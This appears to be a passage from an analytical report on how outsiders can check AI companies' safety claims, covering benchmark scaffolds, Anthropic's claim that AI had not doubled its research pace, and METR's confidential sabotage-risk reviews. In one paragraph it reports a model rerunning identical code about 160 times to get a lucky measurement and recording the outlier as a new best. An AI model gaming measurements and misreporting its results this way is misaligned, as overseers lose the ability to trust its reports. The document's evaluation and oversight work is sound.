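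Developers now explain their scores better. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra states that each score is the maximum across all levels of reasoning effort and that the product customers use may behave slightly differently. A footnote says that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own scaffold. But the main table puts this next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the standard scaffold, which is still an impressive improvement over Sol.

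OpenAI also changed some of the scores during the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived versions of the page. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then returned to 4.2%. Sol's score on an internal hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, apparently because somebody had used a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell. The company attributed such differences to the exact model version, scaffold and run, and said it had corrected the figures to best estimate the available models' performance. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders couldn't check it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card omitted the number of questions in the test of false statements.

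### Why safety claims need the strongest scaffold

A score from a public scaffold is a lower bound that outsiders can check, so public scaffolds suit claims that a model can do something. They also suit comparisons between models. Epoch recommends a standard scaffold for these comparisons and leading commercial products for finding out what the best models can do.

A weak scaffold understates what a model can do, which is dangerous when the score is used to claim that the model is safe. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR told evaluators to use the best scaffold available, and assumed that AI companies would have much better ones than METR's public examples. If a model failed for a trivial reason, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command, evaluators were to fix the problem or count the attempt as a success. At the end, they were to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve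 the score dramatically. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

Even the best single scaffold can understate what a determined user could do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 tasks that involve reproducing published research. The model solved 32 tasks (82.1%) with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Since the totals were equal, it must have solved six of those 12 with only the first scaffold and six with only the second. Someone who tried both would have solved 38 of the 39 tasks (97%), which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can recognise success.

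The advantage developers get from keeping a scaffold private varies widely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, finds that companies' own scores on a popular programming benchmark exceed the best open-source results by only 2 to 4% for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. Outsiders have spent years building scaffolds for such benchmarks, but they have had no chance to build one for Anthropic's kernel task, where a new scaffold more than doubled the result.

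A private scaffold can also be worse than a public one. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, says its software raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This claim is advertising, and the result would be less impressive if it came from the public games rather than the hidden ones. Still, a developer making a safety claim should try the best public scaffolds as well as its own.

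Scores may not become less dependent on scaffolds as models improve. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On programming tasks, the spread between scaffolds was about 16 points for GPT-4o and only about 4 for much stronger Claude models, though high scores leave less room for differences. But on the harder questions, Anthropic's most capable model in the study gained the most from a structured scaffold.

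Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. They tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, and Anthropic's card describes the results as lower bounds because performance was still rising when the model reached its token limit. The model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system, but this is weak evidence that an attacker with a larger token budget would also fail.

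### What companies disclose about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, compared eight companies' disclosures about elicitation with the methods that the EU's code of practice requires. It looked at one model from each company, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some of their methods. Google DeepMind, for example, reported giving its model 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported using special training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but did not specify in its system card which methods it used in which tests. The institute found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

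Disclosing a method doesn't establish that it was good enough. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of apparently poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

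Stein-Perlman admits to picking striking cases, so they can't show how common such gaps are. The post's more damaging complaint is that the companies mostly failed to explain why their results implied safety. Better elicitation is expensive, but a company can explain its reasoning in a paragraph. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but not what result would have shown that they had got there. o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of its four biology tests.

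Some of these disputes are out of date because companies no longer claim that the capability is absent. OpenAI accepts that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so nobody needs to ask whether the hacking tests were hard enough to show that Astra falls below it.

A reporting standard can at least make omissions obvious. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers so that third parties can assess the tests. It warns against reporting results only for models with safeguards on. Such results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone got around the safeguards.

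### Making the scores checkable

The easiest improvement is to publish two scores, one with a public scaffold and one with the developer's strongest scaffold. ARC Prize now does this for ARC-AGI-3, labels each result, and documents both methods in its public testing software. Readers get a lower bound they can check, and they can see from the gap between the scores how much depends on the scaffold. If Anthropic had published only the 190 for Opus 4.6, readers would not have known there was reason to worry. They still have to take the higher score on trust unless outsiders can run that scaffold too.

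Releasing the strongest scaffold would solve this, but it could help competitors, and a hacking scaffold could also help criminals. A developer could instead let outsiders run the scaffold on its servers without seeing the code. They could confirm the score but not check whether the scaffold contained hints about the answers.

Open evaluation frameworks make reruns much easier. Epoch runs its own tests with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's public software, and publishes the exact FrontierMath prompt. But a framework can't prevent faults in the service that supplies the model. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, technical errors affected 8 of 48, and Epoch generally had to count these as failures. MiniMax reported that its model's score on another benchmark differed by 23 points depending on which interface the tester used.

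Zhang and colleagues propose that evaluators either fix one scaffold for all models or test every model with several scaffolds. A fixed scaffold gives a ranking that may hold only for that scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured agreement between scaffolds on a scale from 0 to 1 and found about 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on another. Testing every model with several scaffolds avoids the problem but is expensive. One run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000. At $20,000 a run, testing five models with four scaffolds and three repetitions would cost $1.2 million.

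Independent reruns are the best check on claims about released models, as the o3 case shows. They usually come too late for safety claims, which companies make before release. Epoch published its result four months after OpenAI's announcement. That delay did little harm because the claim was about mathematics, but a similar delay could do great harm if the claim were about weapons. A safety claim needs a second team with early access to the model and the freedom to build its own scaffold. METR's guidelines recommend a similar check after the fact, in which another team tries to improve significantly on the reported score.

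Developers could publish the tasks from internal tests once they stop relying on them. Anthropic no longer uses the kernel task to decide whether a model is dangerous, so it would lose little if later models trained on the answers. Outsiders could then try their own scaffolds on models that are still available and see how much the original scores understated what those models could do.

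## The claim that AI had not doubled the pace of research at Anthropic

For most of 2026, Anthropic maintained that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. The claim was probably true when the company first made it, but the evidence for it that outsiders could check grew weaker with each new model. In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

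The claim concerns a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, Anthropic described two ways for a model to cross it. The model could be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, so that two years of progress took only one. Anthropic's worry is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it meant the threshold to catch the early stages of such a loop. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

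Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, not faster progress from hiring more people or buying more computers. Anthropic also did not equate doubling each researcher's output with doubling progress, because research depends on computing power too and successive improvements get harder to find.

Anthropic used to support the claim with rule-out tests, including the kernel task, but recent models had passed nearly all of them. The only mark Mythos Preview missed was the 40-hour mark on a compiler-writing task, where it passed 77% of the hardest tests and needed 90%. The rule-out tests could therefore no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

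An outside partner gave Mythos Preview a harder problem, an unpublished machine-learning task whose solution depended on five insights. It rediscovered four of them, which the partner thought would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. Opus 4.6 had found two. Mythos Preview was short of time, so the card describes the results as lower bounds, and lower bounds on capability cannot support a safety claim.

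### Asking the staff

Because its tests were saturated, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own research staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The company said none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says this argument depended mainly on the survey.

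METR's May review found that the lowest answer the survey offered was "below 50%". Someone who gave the model a 1% chance would therefore have chosen the same answer as someone who gave it a 45% chance, but only the 1% would support a claim of very low risk. Anthropic followed up with five people, one of whom never directly gave the "below 50%" answer. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. The cautious choice in a safety claim would have been to count it as a yes, or at least to report it as missing.

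Follow-up questions can introduce their own bias. Anthropic later said that these conversations had lowered the numbers. The lower numbers may have been more accurate, since people can easily misread a question about replacing a colleague. But if a company questions only the people who gave alarming answers, it will correct the misunderstandings that made the model look too strong and miss those that made it look too weak.

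METR also thought the sample was too small. All 16 answers were negative, which is compatible with up to 17% of all researchers saying yes, by the formula for a run of failures. Asking more people would narrow this range, but it would still describe what researchers believe rather than what the model can do. METR had found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one.

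Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up research considerably before it could replace a single researcher. METR pointed out that Anthropic's report had overlooked this possibility.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any important field. The conclusion was therefore sound, but the best public evidence for it came from outside Anthropic's report.

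Before METR published this review, Anthropic had surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic didn't hold clarifying conversations this time, though it suspected they would have lowered these numbers too. It described the results as consistent with the model being below the threshold. This is true but weak, because the results are also consistent with a model that greatly accelerates research without replacing anyone.

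The participants' complaints about Mythos Preview are more informative than their votes. They said that it struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and check its own work. Anthropic added examples from daily use. In one, the model sped up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one outlier as a new best. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory answers to a question about Anthropic's own programming interface before the user asked it to run a simple test that settled the question.

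These are believable reasons to doubt that the model could do a researcher's job. But Anthropic chose the examples, and they don't show how often the model fails. Anthropic based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, which came from talking to employees and watching how research was going. In the card, Anthropic calls this judgement informed but admits that its basis is hard to explain to outsiders.

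### A bound from the overall pace

The Mythos Preview card also introduced a better argument, which is that if Anthropic's overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. The overall pace reflects extra staff, extra computing power and new ideas as well as help from AI, so crediting AI with the whole of any increase overstates its contribution. Overstating it is the safe error for a safety claim, and this approach doesn't require separating the causes.

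A steady pace of progress is good evidence that AI has not doubled it, but a faster pace may have other causes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. The models of early 2024 could do very little research, so something other than automated research must have caused most of that near-doubling.

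A steady pace can also hide AI's contribution if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that the pace would halve without AI. If AI then doubles it, the pace stays the same, and the argument would wrongly imply that AI had contributed nothing. In August, thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered this explanation for why the measured pace looked so much steadier than AI progress felt, but thought it was a stretch.

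To measure the pace, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index, which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and is usually written as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap.

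Anthropic fitted its version to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they will get different numbers. Few models have scores on both public and private benchmarks, so the connection between the two sets of data is also weak.

The index becomes less precise as models approach perfect scores on the benchmarks. In the formula above, going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67%, so a tiny error in a score near 100% has a large effect on *C*. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its index score had wide error bars.

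Anthropic then plotted the index scores of its models over time, using only models that had set a new company record. It fitted one straight line up to a chosen model, the breakpoint, and another from that model onwards, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. If the index had been rising by one point a month and then rose by two, this slope ratio would be 2. Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

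The range is wide because the later line depends on few models. If it starts at the model just before Mythos Preview, its slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Anthropic tried leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared. It still found an upward bend, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different but reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's lead look larger or smaller.

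A safety claim based on these ratios would have to use the highest, and even the lowest is only just under 2. The bound therefore failed in the first system card that used it. If the line had stayed straight, Anthropic could have supported its claim with a single graph.

### Explaining the bend

The claim could still be true even though the bound had failed, because something other than AI might have caused the speed-up. Anthropic argued that something else had. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advances were too sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but the public learned only that researchers had made advances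 and did not think AI had helped much.

Even someone who had heard the interviews might doubt the claim. A researcher who thinks of a new training method will naturally remember it as a human idea. But Claude may have given the researcher time to think of it, or allowed them to test it sooner, by writing the code. Interviews are a good way to find out who had an idea, but not how long it would have taken to develop without AI.

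Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. Any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend cannot show what Mythos Preview itself contributes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one.

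Some employees had credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, as it had concentrated on claims in the model's favour. Checking such claims can expose exaggerated successes, but it won't find contributions that nobody noticed.

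### What a fourfold gain in productivity implies

Anthropic's last argument is the easiest for outsiders to test because it includes numbers. The company asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic argued that this was not enough to double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

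A simple way to examine this is to suppose that progress grows as *g*^*e*, where *g* is the gain in productivity and *e* is an exponent between 0 and 1. If *e* is 1, researchers who work four times as fast make progress four times as fast. If *e* is 0, their speed makes no difference because computing power is all that matters. Progress doubles when *g*^*e* = 2, which means that

*e* = ln 2 / ln *g*.

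For a fourfold gain, the break-even exponent is 0.5, so Anthropic's conclusion holds only if the true exponent is lower.

Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent that the card doesn't state. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain, then 40^*e* = 2 and *e* is about 0.19. With that exponent, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

Greenblatt thinks the exponent is much higher. His model assumes that research progress grows as (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. Research accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress in the model, and larger training runs account for the rest. Making researchers faster doesn't make the training runs larger, so if the computing power for experiments stays the same,

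pace of progress = (2/3) × *g*^*e* + 1/3.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and considers values as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent | Pace of progress with a fourfold gain | Gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | about 1.75 times | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7-fold |

A cautious analyst would have to use 0.7, which puts the pace above the threshold. Greenblatt's central estimate puts it narrowly below. Anthropic's figure of 40 is outside this range, since it would require an exponent of about 0.25. According to Greenblatt, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that doubling the pace would take about an eightfold gain.

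These exponents are largely matters of judgement. Greenblatt explains his assumptions but doesn't derive the exponents from an experiment. Anthropic refers to its "best estimates" without giving them, so outsiders cannot tell why its answer differs so much. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its model, even informally, or let a third party review it.

The choice of average also matters. If half the staff report a twofold gain and half an eightfold gain, the geometric mean is 4, but the group's total output has grown fivefold, assuming everyone was equally productive before. In Greenblatt's central model, a fivefold gain raises the pace of progress by a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2.

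### Fourfold what?

Greenblatt's main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't said what it meant by a fourfold gain. His formula requires a strong definition, in which using AI is as good as having every employee do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast without AI. A company might instead mean that AI is as good as having four times as many employees, which would be worth much less because research projects have steps that must be done one after another.

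Employees might also have answered the easier question of how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. This would overstate the gain if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher asks Claude for 20 charts that would take a week to draw by hand. Without Claude, the researcher might have drawn the two most useful ones in half a day and lost very little by skipping the rest.

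Greenblatt's rough guess was that AI made Anthropic's staff the equivalent of about 1.55 times as fast. By his formula, this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He thought it very unlikely that the true figure was 4 in the strong sense. If he were convinced it was, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

The claim could still be true if the survey had greatly exaggerated the gain, but then Anthropic had given very little evidence about its size. Greenblatt pointed out that Mythos Preview was not publicly available and that this survey was almost the only direct public evidence of its effect on research. He asked for the exact wording of the question, how long people had spent answering it, and how much the company's leaders believed the result.

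Other measurements also suggest that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew earlier research had found a gap between how much AI seemed to help and how much it did.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. A conservative safety argument needs a figure that overstates the gain, but this one is too high to show that AI had not doubled the pace of research. With Greenblatt's central exponent, an eightfold gain makes progress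 2.4 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the same code figure to estimate a lower bound on how much coding agents had increased researchers' output. Several standard economic models all implied that output had more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree. Even if the estimate is right, Anthropic's claim could still be true, because in Greenblatt's central model a twofold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

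Simple public arguments had thus produced a lower bound on the speedup that was too low to refute the claim and an upper bound that was too high to support it. Only people with access to Anthropic's internal data had much hope of finding the true figure.

### The August report

Anthropic's next risk report described the situation on 15 July 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the pace had doubled. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company had an internal model more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it.

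The report included a new test, CoBench. As thezvi describes it, the test measures how often a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

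CoBench gave Anthropic a measurable margin again, using problems from real research. But outsiders can't see the problems or check whether 85% is the right mark. The margin is also smaller than it looks, because Model 2 scored 12.5 points more than Mythos 5, and two more improvements of that size would pass 85%. The test is also about replacing researchers, so a model could score 62.8% and still double the pace of research by helping the people who remain.

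Anthropic used its index again to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of research. The recent Opus models were on the old trend line and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but the company still did not believe that AI had caused the jump to Mythos. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index, about a month's progress, although it did much better on CoBench. thezvi suspected that the index understated Model 2's value for research because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and had not given it a full range of general skills. If so, the bound had a new weakness, because an index of general ability can rise slowly while a company builds models that are especially good at speeding up its research.

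Anthropic also explained that it regarded a doubling as an early warning of a runaway process, in which automated AI research would have the effect of scaling AI up by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. This is reasonable, since a doubling would be far less dangerous than that. But a warning threshold should be easy to trigger, so a developer that isn't sure whether it has crossed one should assume that it has.

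The wording of the threshold had changed by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic would now cross the threshold when it observed or expected overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI could plausibly explain this. In April, a speed-up had counted only if AI had caused it. Under the July wording, a plausible connection is enough, so interviews that leave some doubt about the cause no longer keep a model below the threshold. (The comparison with the fastest earlier rate works in Anthropic's favour, because it makes the required pace higher than a comparison with the average would.)

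In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

### The pace doubles

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI had sped up its research rose during the autumn. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a new Haiku model.

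METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as METR's review, estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

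Outsiders could not have obtained this result from public data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Without them, as thezvi notes, a reader could still have argued that Anthropic had made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. An index of released models only can't provide an upper bound on a company's progress if the company hasn't released its best models.

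METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of it, and Rodriguez gives METR's best guess as about 80%. Most of the reasoning behind that figure is missing from the public version because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

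METR's findings don't show that Anthropic was wrong in April. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, which fits what Anthropic's researchers had said in interviews. According to Rodriguez, a research breakthrough or a burst of hiring might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model also said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With a 12-fold gain, the break-even exponent in the simple formula falls from 0.5 to 0.28. Anthropic's implied exponent of 0.19 is still below that and gives a pace of 1.6. But Greenblatt's central model gives a pace of almost 3, at the very top of the range that METR considered believable.

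METR's estimate makes it possible to check these numbers against each other. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. For a 12-fold gain to produce that result, the exponent in Greenblatt's model would have to be about 0.32, near the bottom of his range. If the exponent is 0.55, the gain is only about fourfold, and the staff overestimated it by a factor of three. Either way, one of the inputs people had been arguing about since April was well off.

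Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the version of the policy. Under the April wording, a pace 1.8 times as fast due to AI would fall slightly short of a doubling, although the uncertainty is far larger than the shortfall. Under the July wording, the overall pace has to double, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the redacted version alone that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic had stated in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

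Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

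## Review by outsiders who see the private evidence

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled came from a confidential review, so readers can't repeat the analysis. Readers who accept the estimate are relying on METR's competence, its access to the evidence and its independence from Anthropic. Even a skilled and honest reviewer can reach the wrong answer if the company shows it a misleading selection of files, and a reviewer with full access may soften its findings because it hopes to be invited back.

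Unlike someone who only reruns a test, a reviewer can question the company, and the answers may expose mistakes that wouldn't show up in any test score.

### What METR asks for

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes its first review of this kind, which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of its risk report, a copy with the planned redactions, and a critique by an internal team that tests the company's safety arguments. METR also received unpublished test data and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold.

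METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on, and asked the company whether it could confirm each one. These were among the assumptions:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability relevant to the thresholds.
- METR's access to the model was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.
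- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for an accurate upper bound on dangerous capabilities.

Any upper bound on the model's abilities depends on assumptions like these, and outsiders can't check them by rerunning a test.

Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much Opus 4's effective training compute exceeded that of earlier models.

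One interview offers little protection against a company that wants to mislead its reviewer. But METR's questions led Anthropic to find an apparently honest mistake. Anthropic first reported that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before answering. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

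Private answers can also change how much a reviewer trusts the rest of the evidence. In the review of Claude Opus 4.6 described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but also slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the other experiments.

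Companies usually revise their reports after seeing a reviewer's criticisms, so a review of the final version can make the original look better than it was. METR therefore published two reviews in March 2026 and two in May. In each pair, one review assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other took Anthropic's revisions into account. METR recommends that readers use the review of the original report. In March, Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

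### Judging what the company leaves out

METR judges a company's redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** how much the company removed, and what kind of material it was.
- **Justification:** whether the reasons it gave in public are good ones.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions are a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether anything it removed matters to a disagreement between the reviewer and the company.

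Even a justified redaction can be material, in which case readers of the public version can't properly judge the dispute for themselves.

In the March review, METR examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR thought this label was broadly appropriate, although one of the passages contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic had redacted the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to what the public knows about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

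These criteria cover only what a company cuts from its report. A company can avoid the scrutiny by never putting the evidence in the report, so a report with no redactions may disclose less than one with many. In May, Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions, but the section under review relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published those.

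### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR separately rates whether the company provides enough information, whether its reasoning is rigorous, and whether METR agrees. The updated May review of the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research shows why separate ratings are useful.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
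| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR accepted the first and last claims but was not convinced that the first was enough to establish a low risk. A single overall verdict, such as "METR agrees that the risk is very low", would have been accurate, but readers might have taken it as an endorsement of Anthropic's argument, which METR considered inadequate.

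METR's severity labels are easier to misread. It calls an issue "critical" only if the issue makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. By May, evidence from outside Anthropic's report already supported that conclusion, so even a serious flaw in the company's argument was unlikely to count as critical. METR called no issues critical, but it wrote that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

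### Who can stop a review from appearing

In October 2025, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic read METR's review before publication. The two organisations informally understood that this prior reading was meant to prevent leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. For the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it didn't use. In March, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models. Nothing was redacted in May.

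Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared. But a veto can influence a review without being used, because reviewers know about it while writing. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block publication.

METR came closer to this kind of review with its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. METR could read the unedited reasoning of the companies' most capable internal models. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR then wrote that report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

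The companies did have other ways to limit what the public learned. A company could leave without METR announcing it, as long as the company had not yet approved the release of any private information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left this way, the public report would have described only the other four, and readers would have had no way of knowing that the two had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise private facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions.

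METR said it offered the companies a silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with them. It also objected to relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and described the project as a pilot that was not designed to provide strong accountability.

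Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary good practice. The concern is that METR applied this standard specifically to unflattering claims. If a reviewer demands stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, its report will be too favourable even if every sentence in it is true.

### When Anthropic has to seek a review

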